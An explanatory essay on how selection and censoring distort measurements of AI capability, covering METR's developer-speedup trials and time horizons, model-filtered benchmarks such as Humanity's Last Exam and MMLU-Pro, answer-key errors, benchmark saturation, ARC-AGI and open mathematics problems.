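The 20-hour task also may not belong in the average, because a developer who would never have spent 20 hours on it by hand has not saved 18 hours by doing it with AI. METR (2026) therefore distinguishes the speedup on tasks people did before they had AI, the speedup on tasks they choose now that they have it, and the increase in the value of what they produce.

In its example, an engineer spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pieces of code, each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a piece of code. The old day's work would now take 6 hours, so the speedup on old tasks is 8/6, or 33%. But the engineer still works eight hours, and now produces four documents and eight pieces of code. That would have taken 12 hours without AI, so the speedup on new tasks is 12/8, or 50%. If the value of a day's work is the square root of the product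 of documents and pieces of code, it rises from 4 to 5.7, or by 41%.

If AI makes writing code five times as fast instead of twice as fast, and each piece used to take five hours, the three figures are further apart, at 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks. The order is the same whenever people divide their time sensibly and know how much AI helps with each task. The first trial suggests they may not know this.

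METR's "lower bound" is therefore most convincing for the speedup on the tasks that developers now choose. For the speedup on the tasks they did before AI, some of the withheld tasks may not belong in the sample, because developers wouldn't have done them then. METR (2026) suspects that both of its trials used a mixture of these two kinds of tasks.

None of these speedups measures capability. In the first trial, 75% of developers said they read every line of AI-written code, and checking can take all the time that even a fully capable system saves. Becker and colleagues also had early evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone as an agent, could often get the core of these tasks right, although it left out documentation and tests. Yet a model of the same generation slowed developers down on the same kind of work.

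A large speedup doesn't prove that AI can complete a task either. If AI does nine hours of a ten-hour task in moments and the developer has to do the last hour, AI has cut the time by 90% on a task it cannot complete.

### Measuring the effect without a no-AI group

METR listed several ways to fix the trial, but most of them would replace one kind of selection with another. Assigning each developer to work either always or never with AI would remove the reason to withhold particular tasks, but even fewer people would agree to a study that might bar them from using AI entirely. Higher pay and shorter experiments might persuade more developers to take part.

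Survey respondents don't have to give up AI. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with it. Respondents reported a smaller median increase in the value of their work, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so this sample is selected too. METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed in the first trial.

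Another approach estimates productivity gains from the amount of code produced. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, a standard economic model implies that each researcher's total output rose by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Kwa, a METR researcher, settled on about 2.5 (Kwa 2026), though not all of Kwa's colleagues agree with the analysis. If AI writes 1.83 times as much code for the same purpose, a rough figure from the first trial, the estimate falls to around 2. The model assumes that researchers spend their time where it does the most good, but they may write more code partly because AI has made it fun.

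METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Different analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. These figures measure a whole company's progress, which also depends on computing power, so they can't replace the missing result on individual developers. Outsiders can't fully check them because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

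METR's latest experiment, published on November 30 as *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids withheld tasks by giving every participant the same one. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, which removes the main reason that developers gave for refusing. But the speedup compares two models on a single task, so the pilot doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

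## Benchmarks that AI has not yet solved

The developers in METR's trial withheld some of the tasks on which AI would have helped most, although METR wanted those tasks included. Benchmark makers often deliberately remove the tasks that AI does best. The builders of a *model-filtered benchmark* try the questions on existing models and drop those that the models answer correctly. Researchers also replace whole benchmarks with harder ones once the leading models get nearly everything right, so the benchmarks in use at any date are mostly ones that AI hasn't solved yet. Both practices lower the scores that people quote as evidence of AI's limits.

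### How builders filter questions

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and MMLU-Pro is its harder successor. BigCodeBench tests whether models can write working programs, and BigCodeBench-Hard is a harder subset of it. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) gives the rules used to make both harder versions. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium made Humanity's Last Exam and describe how in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

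| Benchmark | Rule | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Drop a question if more than half of eight models answer it correctly | 6,580 of MMLU's 14,042 questions, after a later review |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | Keep a task only if fewer than half of a panel of models solve it (among other criteria) | 148 of 1,140 tasks |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Reject a question if current models can answer it, or if they do no worse than guessing on a multiple-choice question | About 13,000 questions from 70,000 attempts, cut to 2,500 after expert review |

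Humanity's Last Exam has the strictest rule. MMLU-Pro keeps a question that four of the eight models can answer, but Humanity's Last Exam sought questions that none of its models could answer, and offered $500,000 in prizes for good ones. Fewer than one attempt in five produced a question that stumped the models. That isn't quite the share of questions the models failed, because the exam encouraged contributors to alter a question if a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning.

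A score of 5% on the exam therefore doesn't mean that a model can answer 5% of expert questions. The exam's makers acknowledge that the low scores are "partially by design". As with the tasks that people still do, correcting the score would require results on the questions that contributors threw away.

The filter also distorts comparisons with people. Dubach's 53-point gap between human experts and the top model came from questions that the makers had screened against models but not against experts. If they had instead thrown out every question that a panel of experts could answer, the experts would have started near 0%.

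### The same model, tested twice

Suppose a benchmark builder has 1,000 questions and one model. The model always solves 600 of them, solves 200 half the time, and never solves the other 200, so its average score is 70%. The builder runs the model once on each question and keeps only the questions it gets wrong.

| | All questions | Expected number kept | Expected correct on a second run |
|---|---|---|---|
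| Always solves | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| Solves half the time | 200 | 100 | 50 |
| Never solves | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 300 | 50 |

The model scored 0% on these 300 questions in the run that the builder used as a filter, and 50/300, or about 17%, in the second run. The score rose even though the model had not changed, because it was unlucky on 100 of the questions in the first run and was not unlucky on all of them again. This effect is called regression to the mean. Someone who saw only these two scores might mistake the rise for progress. The second score alone might also make the model look very weak, although it can answer 70% of the original questions.

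Builders can reduce the rise by testing more than once. If they keep only questions the model has failed three times, about 25 of the questions it gets right half the time survive, along with the 200 it always fails, and it scores 12.5/225, or roughly 6%, on the next run. This stricter filter makes the score more repeatable but the set less representative, so the gap between 6% and 70% is even larger.

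Models available before the release of the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam scored between 2.7% and 8.5% on its final version. The accompanying paper, "Humanity's Last Exam," attributes these nonzero scores to noise, since a model can answer a question correctly on one run and not on another. It warns that small changes near zero aren't strong evidence of progress. GPT-5, released later, scored 25.3%, which is too high to dismiss as noise.

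Even a large rise in score can be partly an effect of the filter if the newer model wasn't used in it. Suppose a second model also averages 70% on the 1,000 questions, but its failures are independent of the first model's. It would score about 70% on the 300 questions that the first model failed. Two equally good models would then be 53 points apart, only because the questions were selected using one model's failures. A forum post, *Quick list of some ways benchmarks might be (accidentally) misleading*, gives Humanity's Last Exam as an example of a test that can make other models look more improved than they are. Real models tend to fail many of the same questions, so the effect should be much smaller than 53 points.

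### Wrong answers in the key

When a benchmark builder keeps only the questions a model fails, the share with wrong answer keys rises, because correct answers to those questions are marked wrong. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 keys are wrong, and that the model solves 80% of the other 950 questions. It fails 190 of those, and is also marked wrong on all 50 with wrong keys, assuming it never gives the same wrong answer as the key. The builder keeps 240 questions, and about 21% of them have wrong keys, up from 5% before filtering. A model that answered every question correctly would score only 79% on this benchmark.

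The problem gets worse as the models used for filtering get better:

| Share of sound questions the model solves | Sound questions kept | Wrong keys kept | Wrong keys as a share of the kept set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 80% | 190 | 50 | 21% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 98% | 19 | 50 | 72% |

Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder ran 12 models on 5,406 MMLU questions and examined 69 on which the answer was in dispute. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), 63 of those answer keys were wrong, which is 91% of the disputed questions but only 1.2% of all the questions tested.

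FutureHouse, which builds AI research tools, estimated that about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers in Humanity's Last Exam were wrong or misleading. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* notes that expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully check its accuracy. Scale AI later did its own check of biology and chemistry questions from the exam and found an error rate of 18%.

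A team at Alibaba did the largest audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They went through all 2,500 questions, judged 668 sound as they stood, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. More of the original exam was usable than the 27% judged sound, because many of the repairs fixed only the written explanation, which has no effect on scores.

Zhai and colleagues then tested the models on the text-only questions before and after the repairs. Scores rose by 30 to 40 percentage points where the team had changed the question or its answer key. GPT-5.2, for example, rose from 14% to 52% on these repaired questions and from 33% to 43% on the whole text-only set. The other models gained 8 to 12 points on the whole set. For most of the models, the gain on the whole set was about 26% of the gain on the repaired questions, which implies that the team had repaired roughly a quarter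 of the text-only questions.

Their results also suggest that the filter was responsible. After the repairs, all seven models in the results table did better on the repaired questions than on the whole set, as we would expect if some fairly easy questions had got into the exam only because their keys were wrong. But the team used models' answers as evidence when checking keys and proposing repairs. Although human experts made the final decisions, the repaired keys may still be biased towards answers that models tend to give, which would also raise the scores.

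These errors don't fully account for the exam's low scores. If correcting them had added 10 points to the 37.5% that Dubach cited, the gap with human experts would have shrunk by about a fifth.

### The cost of helping to choose the questions

When several models filter the questions, each one in effect votes on every question by passing or failing it. Li proved in November 2026 that a model's own vote can never raise its score.

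For most questions, replacing a model M on the panel with an outside model would make no difference, because the other votes decide the outcome. It matters only when the rest of the panel is exactly at the threshold and the two models disagree. M's vote then keeps the question if M fails it and removes the question if M passes it, so having M on the panel instead of the outside model can only add questions that M fails and remove questions that M passes.

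Let s be M's score on the set chosen with the outsider in its seat. M's vote adds e questions, all of which it fails, and removes l questions, all of which it passes, leaving n questions. The loss from voting is then

(e × s + l × (1 − s))/n

which can't be negative. Suppose the outsider's panel keeps 100 questions and M solves 30 of them. If M's vote adds 10 questions and removes 6, M solves 24 out of 104, and its score falls from 30% to 23%. The proof requires that the answers which voted are also the answers that get scored. If someone runs M again, as in the 1,000-question example, it can win back some of the loss.

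Li measured the loss by drawing many random panels of models from stored results. On BigCodeBench, a member lost 4.07 points on panels of 8 and 0.39 on panels of 96. When Li applied MMLU-Pro's rule to MMLU, the loss was 6.48 points on panels of 8 and 1.03 on panels of 64. One vote seldom decides the outcome on a large panel, so the loss on BigCodeBench shrank roughly in inverse proportion to panel size, though it shrank more slowly on MMLU.

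The filter also affected answers that weren't used in the vote. BigCodeBench gives each task in two formats, one with detailed instructions and one with a shorter description. When panels of 8 voted with their answers to the detailed version, members still lost 1.24 points on the short version, about a third of their loss on the detailed one. A model's failures are therefore partly stable, and changing the prompt doesn't remove the disadvantage.

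Models from the same family as a voting model can also score lower. Li compared panels on which four of the eight models came from one family, such as Llama or Qwen, with panels that had only one model from that family. On the questions chosen by the panels with four, the family's models that had never voted scored 0.66 points lower relative to similar models from other families. The effect appeared in six of the seven families, but was under one point in each.

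A few points matter when two models are close, so one might expect filtering to scramble the rankings. Whether it can depends on how much the builders removed. If a share W of the questions is gone, the lead of one model over another on the full set is

(1 − W) × lead on the kept questions + W × lead on the removed questions

BigCodeBench-Hard keeps only 13% of BigCodeBench's tasks, so a small deficit on the tasks the builders removed could reverse a ranking. A model that leads by 4 points on BigCodeBench-Hard would trail on the full benchmark if it were more than about 0.6 points behind on the removed tasks.

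Li found limited evidence that this happens. On BigCodeBench-Hard, 935 of 11,628 pairs of models were in the opposite order from the full benchmark, but random subsets of the same size gave between 615 and 975, and no single reversal was statistically clear. On the MMLU questions kept in MMLU-Pro, 261 of 2,775 pairs were in the opposite order, compared with 16 to 39 expected from random subsets. Most of these pairs involved models that were close to guessing on the harder questions, so their order meant little. Among models that scored at least 30%, 7 of 595 pairs changed order, as expected by chance.

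The exception was Llama 2, whose family had held four of the eight votes for MMLU-Pro. When Li added models descended from the voters, 36 reversals were statistically clear, and in all of them a descendant of Llama 2 lost its lead. Li can't fully separate the effect of the votes from that of MMLU-Pro's later human review. Still, the pattern suggests that a model-filtered benchmark usually ranks unrelated models sensibly but is less trustworthy for the models used to filter it and their close relatives. Even a fair ranking may not give a fair estimate of ability, because the filter can take 50 points off every model's score without changing their order.

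### What happens to solved benchmarks

Even if builders never filtered a question, the tests in use would still give a poor idea of how much AI can do, because people replace tests once models do well on them. *Humanity's Last Exam* gives this as the reason for creating a new test, noting that leading models were scoring above 90% on MMLU. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) called GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, "clearly saturated", along with many other tests of its type.

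Suppose that the best model scores 10% on each new benchmark and gains 20 points a year, and that researchers replace each benchmark when the score reaches 90%. If the replacements are evenly spread over time, the average score on the benchmarks in use is always 50%. Every year, someone could accurately report that the best AI averages only 50% on current benchmarks. If AI improved twice as fast, the average would still be 50%, but each benchmark would last two years instead of four. In this example, the speed of progress can be measured from how long each benchmark lasts, but not from the average score.

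How much of the field's stock of benchmarks has AI used up? Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. To measure it they took the gap between the best and fifth-best models and divided it by the statistical uncertainty in that gap. If the result is R, the saturation index is

exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the top five models are tied and falls towards 0 as their scores spread apart. Akhtar and colleagues classed values of 0.7 or more as high.

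Five models that all score 20% get the same index value as five that all score 95%, so the index can't be used to count the benchmarks AI has solved. In principle, Akhtar and colleagues reserve "saturation" for scores near the ceiling and call a low-scoring tie "stagnation". Stagnation can end suddenly. In slides for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first ARC-AGI test as an example of a plateau that a breakthrough can end.

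The figure of 29 also depends heavily on how the researchers calculated uncertainty. To stop very large tests from dominating, they treated each test as if it had only the square root of its actual number of questions. If the best model scores 90% on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 86%, the test's index is 0.86 (high) when calculated with 20 questions, but 0.05 (low) when calculated with all 400. When the researchers used the full number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although their order hardly changed. The study is therefore good evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than others, but weaker evidence that almost half of them are saturated.

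Of the benchmarks released in the past two years, 43% were highly saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but this trend wasn't statistically significant. The sample also has a survivorship problem. The researchers mostly selected benchmarks that developers were still reporting and that had up-to-date results, so tests the field had already abandoned could easily be missing.

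Retiring benchmarks does the most harm when people forget the ones that were retired. Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation is good news if the benchmark was a valid test of some task, because the task is then solved. A summary of what AI can do should include saturated benchmarks that were valid tests alongside the new ones, for the same reason that it should still include chess.

### Two rounds of ARC-AGI

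The ARC-AGI tests show how long a benchmark can remain unsolved. Their problems are chosen to be easy for people and hard for AI. This differs from dropping questions that a model has already answered, but it also makes a low first score likely. ARC-AGI-2 consists of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. ARC-AGI-3 uses small interactive environments, similar to video games without instructions.

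| Test | Early score | Score in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (OpenAI's o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Under 1% (leading models, March 2026) | 70.3% on the standard set-up, 100% on an adapted one (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025) and *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) report the early scores. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the foundation's November results in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

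In March 2026, people could solve every environment in ARC-AGI-3 and the best models could solve almost none. It was correct to say that AI could not do these tasks, but the evidence for a lasting inability to learn in unfamiliar settings was mostly gone about eight months later. ARC-AGI-2 had taken 18 months to go from nearly unsolved to nearly solved.

Regression to the mean can lift a score from 0% to 17% in a contrived example, but it can't explain a rise from 3% to 95.8%. AI may still have improved less on the other tasks these puzzles were supposed to represent, since developers can train models on similar puzzles.

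On ARC-AGI-3, one model scored nearly 30 points higher with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models than with the standard set-up, so the standard score understates its capability. However, the standard set-up is fairer for comparing models from different companies.

### Problems that people have failed to solve

Open problems in mathematics are also unsolved, but for most of their history that meant only that humans had failed to solve them. People have often treated these problems as the outer limit of what a machine might do, reasoning that a problem mathematicians couldn't solve in 50 years must be far beyond a system that struggles with easier work.

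Results from 2026 contradict this. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed were resolved in six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, when no single year had more than four. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

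Human failure turned out to be a poor guide to AI's limits because what it implies about AI depends on whether people and AI find the same things hard. Filtering questions by model failure guarantees that some model failed on the ones kept, but filtering by human failure guarantees only that people did. Suppose that mathematicians have solved 900 of 1,000 problems, and that AI can solve 300 of the 1,000. If what is hard for people has nothing to do with what is hard for AI, AI can solve about 30 of the 100 open problems. If AI can solve only problems that people can also solve, it can solve none of them. The list of open problems is the same in both cases, so we can find out which is true only by having AI try them.

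People also leave problems unsolved for reasons that have little to do with difficulty. A problem may have had few serious attempts because few specialists had the background and most of them were working on other things. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a list of problems posed by Paul Erdős, and hoped that resolving the obscure ones would leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems" to mark the limits of our knowledge. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), 111 problems on the list went from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025. Some had been solved years earlier, but nobody had connected the solution to the list.

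Having AI work on a math problem costs much less than having a mathematician do it. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi reports that OpenAI put the token cost of finding solutions to ten long-standing problems at about $2,000 in total. At about $200 a problem, a company can try thousands, including many that no mathematician would have spent a year on.

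On October 6, OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 major open problems it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of these results were full solutions and another 27% covered special cases. It also reports that only 21% were counterexamples, so the model wasn't just disproving false conjectures.

OpenAI's 372 results cover about 9% of the problems tried and come from one model that spent about three hours of computing on each result. The 32% figure from djbinder covers everybody's efforts over six months on the most famous problems, which also attract the most effort. Neither figure measures the share of open mathematics that AI can solve.

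About 3,600 of the problems still have no result after OpenAI's attempt. Both people and a strong model have now failed to solve them, so they are better evidence of AI's present limits than they were in September. But like any model-filtered set, they can overstate those limits, because the model might solve some of them if OpenAI ran it again.

### What hard benchmarks are good for

Benchmark builders have a sound reason to filter out questions that every model answers correctly, since most builders want to compare models and those questions don't help. Suppose two models both solve 900 of 1,000 questions, and that on the last 100 one solves 60 and the other 40. They score 96% and 94% overall. A tester who can use only 100 questions and picks them at random will probably miss the difference, because the expected gap of 2 points is smaller than its margin of error of about 6. If the tester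 uses the 100 hard questions, the gap is 20 points and the margin of error about 14. The hard questions are therefore much better for finding out which model is ahead, although they give a bad estimate of how much either model can do.

Hard tests also help to find specific weaknesses. At a staff gathering, Epoch AI's team laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, then asked models to find the step in the manual where each part first appears. The best models managed about 40%, while people could do the task in well under half an hour. Epoch AI openly recommends looking for such failures, writing that benchmark builders have to meet "the challenge of finding places where models still struggle". A test found this way can't show how common such failures are. It did show that in May 2026 leading models were unreliable at matching physical parts to diagrams, which a company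 that wanted AI to guide furniture assembly would have needed to know.

If the answer keys are right and the model had a fair set-up, a low score on a filtered benchmark shows that a particular system failed those items on a particular date. A model that scores 10% on 300 sound questions got about 270 of them wrong, however the questions were selected. But it is a mistake to treat the 10% as its score on the whole subject.

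Benchmark builders can also look for AI's weaknesses with questions that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) contains 544 simple prompts, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The researchers chose prompts partly for "shock value", meaning that a failure by a leading model would surprise people. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt. When they had to succeed consistently across groups of four related prompts, the average fell to 85.8%.

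That drop may only be small errors compounding, as they do under the all-or-nothing marking of Harvey's legal benchmark, rather than a separate weakness. At 97% per prompt, with independent errors, a model would get all four right about 89% of the time. It is more useful to know that problems of visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and that giving the models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text.

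## When a test runs out of hard tasks

Dropping the easy questions from a test lowers every model's score. A test with too few hard questions, however, can't measure ability beyond the hardest ones it has. If two models answer everything correctly, one may still be far better.

Statisticians call this *censoring*, which means we know only that a value lies beyond some limit. Bathroom scales that stop at 150 kilograms censor the weight of anyone heavier. Censoring differs from selection, which affects which cases we see at all. When nobody tries AI on a task, there is no score, whereas a censored score exists but gives only a minimum.

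### An exam with too many full marks

The standard method for censored data is *Tobit*, named after the economist James Tobin, who published it in 1958. He was studying household spending on durable goods such as cars, and many households had spent zero. In an exam without enough hard questions, scores pile up at the maximum instead of at zero.

Suppose that 31% of a class get the full 100 marks and 16% get less than 70. Assume that the marks would follow a bell curve if the exam had no maximum. On a bell curve, 31% of cases lie more than half a standard deviation above the average, and 16% lie more than one standard deviation below it. The 30 marks between 70 and 100 therefore cover 1.5 standard deviations, so the standard deviation is 20 marks and the average is 90. Simpler methods give lower answers:

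| What we do with the full marks | Class average |
|---|---|
| Leave those students out | 80 |
| Count each of them as exactly 100 | 86 |
| Estimate how far beyond 100 they would go | 90 |

Leaving out the top students gives the worst answer because it adds a selection problem to the censoring. A real Tobit model uses every mark instead of two percentages, and can also relate the marks to another variable, such as hours of study.

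The method can't rank the students who got full marks. They would average about 113 if the exam had no maximum, but we can't tell who would get 101 and who would get 140. This is a serious limitation when testing AI, because people usually want to know about the best model. We could use earlier models in place of the rest of the class if we assumed that ability keeps rising at its old rate, but that is often what we're trying to find out.

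Censoring can also make progress seem to stop. If models released a year apart would score 60, 80, 100, 120 and 140 on a test with no maximum, they would score 60, 80, 100, 100 and 100 on a test out of 100. Someone who saw only the last three scores might conclude that AI had reached its limit.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, the group that ran the developer trials, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, a scale with no fixed maximum. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. But METR can only measure horizons with the tasks it has, so its longest tasks limit how long a horizon it can measure.

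The first step is to time people. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the 228 tasks behind METR's chart as of May 2026. Most are software tasks, such as writing a function or training a classifier, and a program scores the results. Engineers typically make about four attempts at each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timing, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate.

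METR then has an AI agent try each task six times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The last step is to fit a logistic curve, which relates the chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

A higher α means a more able model, and a higher β means that success falls off faster as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left side is log(1) = 0, so log₂(t) = α/β and the time horizon is

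t = 2^(α/β)

Suppose we measure t in hours and that α and β are both 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. The horizon is then 2¹ = 2 hours, and each doubling of a task's length halves the odds of success. The model would complete 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

A 50% success rate at a given task length is an average over tasks that a model may complete at very different rates. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

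The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people METR times are new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less.

### Why the upper limit becomes vague

To find the length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. Suppose a test's longest tasks are ten that each take a person 16 hours. Assume again that each doubling of length halves the odds of success, and use only these ten tasks to estimate the horizon:

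| Tasks completed, out of ten | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 hours | 4 to 70 hours |
| 8 | 64 hours | 13 to 620 hours |
| 10 | No finite estimate | 36 hours upwards |

Ten tasks are too few for a precise estimate, even in the first row. As the model gets better, the upper end of the interval rises much faster than the lower end, and with a perfect score the interval has no upper end. The 620-hour figure in the second row also depends entirely on the curve keeping its shape far beyond any task in the test.

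METR fits the curve to all its tasks at once, but the short ones add little to the estimate of a strong model's horizon. On the same curve, a model with a 24-hour horizon would complete 92% of two-hour tasks, and one with a 96-hour horizon would complete 98%. A few faulty tasks could easily hide that difference.

Running the model again on the same tasks doesn't help much either. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if repeated runs were independent, an AI's runs on a given task would all succeed or all fail about 60% of the time. The actual figure was 83%. We therefore learn much less from six runs on one long task than from one run on each of six long tasks.

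Claude Opus 4.6 reached this part of the scale in early 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives its horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the uncertainty to the test having few very long tasks, relying on guesswork for how long many of them take humans, and being nearly saturated.

Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about five hours. Going from 5 to 12 hours in that time implies a doubling every two months. But if we hold the 5 hours fixed, the interval for Opus 4.6 allows anything from almost no improvement to a thirteenfold one. The comparison is somewhat more reliable than that range suggests, because both models tried METR's tasks and an unusually easy set would have raised both estimates, but it is still a poor basis for a trend.

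In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. For a model in that range, the chart provided little more than a rough minimum.

Censoring can also cause selection. METR publishes a public model's horizon once it has an estimate that it "can stand behind". If the strongest models' horizons are the hardest to estimate, this rule could keep those models off the chart and make progress look slower. There is no clear sign that this happened, since METR says it skips models because of limited capacity, and it did publish the Mythos figure. But the possibility is a reason not to treat the highest point on the chart as the most that AI could do at the time.

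### Harder tasks in November 2026

METR responded by adding harder tasks. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new tasks with checkable answers. It also found that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

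Going from 1 hour to 27 hours in 20 months is 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. This is slower than one every 3.6 months, but the two horizons come from different sets of tasks, and a calculation from two points is sensitive to errors in either.

The new figure also casts some doubt on how people read the old one. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than 40. After the Opus 4.6 result in March, she already felt that forecast was "much too conservative". The November figure is close to her original guess. However, the new tasks may be harder for AI than old tasks that take people equally long. If so, 27 hours on the new set would represent more ability than 27 hours on the old set.

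Human completion times are a growing problem for tasks this long. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the added tasks as "estimated" to take people far longer than the original ones. If all the estimates near a model's horizon were double the correct times, its measured horizon would be about double the correct value too.

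Timing people on such tasks would be expensive. At a doubling every 3.6 months, making a test's longest task eight times as long keeps the test useful for only three more doublings, or about 11 months. If METR went from 30-hour tasks to 240-hour tasks and timed four people on each of 50 new 240-hour tasks, the timing would take 48,000 hours, or about 24 years of full-time work by one person. Many people could share the work, but METR would still have to find and pay them, so estimates seem likely to replace timings for the longest tasks.

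### The people who didn't finish

The human times also have a selection problem, because METR calculates them from successful attempts only. Suppose four engineers try a task. One finishes in 2 hours, one finishes in 8, and the other two give up after 10. The geometric mean of the successful times is 4 hours, so METR rates this as a four-hour task. But three of the four needed at least 8 hours, if they could do it at all, so a model that completes the task gets too little credit.

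The two failed attempts are censored times, meaning we know only that those engineers would have needed more than 10 hours. Leaving these attempts out discards that information, just as leaving out the top students does in the exam.

In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis from November 29, ErnestScribbler (2026) counted the failed attempts and found that time horizons rose by 28% to 47%. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

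It makes sense that the horizons moved more than the trend did. If every human time were 40% too short, every horizon would be too, and the number of doublings between any two models would stay the same. Even if the earliest model's horizon rose by 28% and the latest one's by 47%, that would add only log₂(1.47/1.28) = 0.2 doublings. There are 4.75 doublings between 1 hour and 27 hours, so the doubling time would change by about 4%.

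ErnestScribbler also tested what happens if the human times are all too long or all too short by as much as people typically differ from each other. This moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would turn a 27-hour horizon into 12 or 62 hours.

METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger engineers, which could bias the trend. This hasn't been tested, but ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check. Suppose the people who tried the 16-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who tried the one-hour tasks. The one-hour group would then have needed 32 hours for the long tasks. A model family that appeared to go from 1 hour to 16, or four doublings, would really have gone from 1 hour to 32, or five doublings, so METR would be overestimating the doubling time by a quarter.

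Leaving out failures makes the human times too short, but another bias makes them too long. METR thinks it probably overestimates how long an expert would need, because professionals usually know far more about their own projects than its engineers know about its tasks. Counting failures therefore corrects the estimate for newcomers, but moves it further from the time needed by people who know the project. The estimate for newcomers is more useful to a firm that wants to know whether AI could replace a freelancer, while a firm thinking about its own senior staff should use the time for people who know the project.

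### Is every doubling the same size?

METR's formula is based on the assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption using 26 AIs' results on the 228 tasks. They replaced the formula's straight line with a flexible curve fitted to the data, and estimated how hard each task was for AI from which systems had completed it.

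The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that stretch, tasks that took people longer were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

If the stretch were almost perfectly flat, a tiny improvement could raise a model's horizon from 2 minutes to 30, which is 3.9 doublings. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that improvement would look like 14 months of progress.

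Nguyen and Fithian found that the flexible curve also predicted results better than a straight line on groups of tasks it hadn't been fitted to, by all 12 of the measures they used. Much of the gain came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest AIs, the two methods gave nearly the same results.

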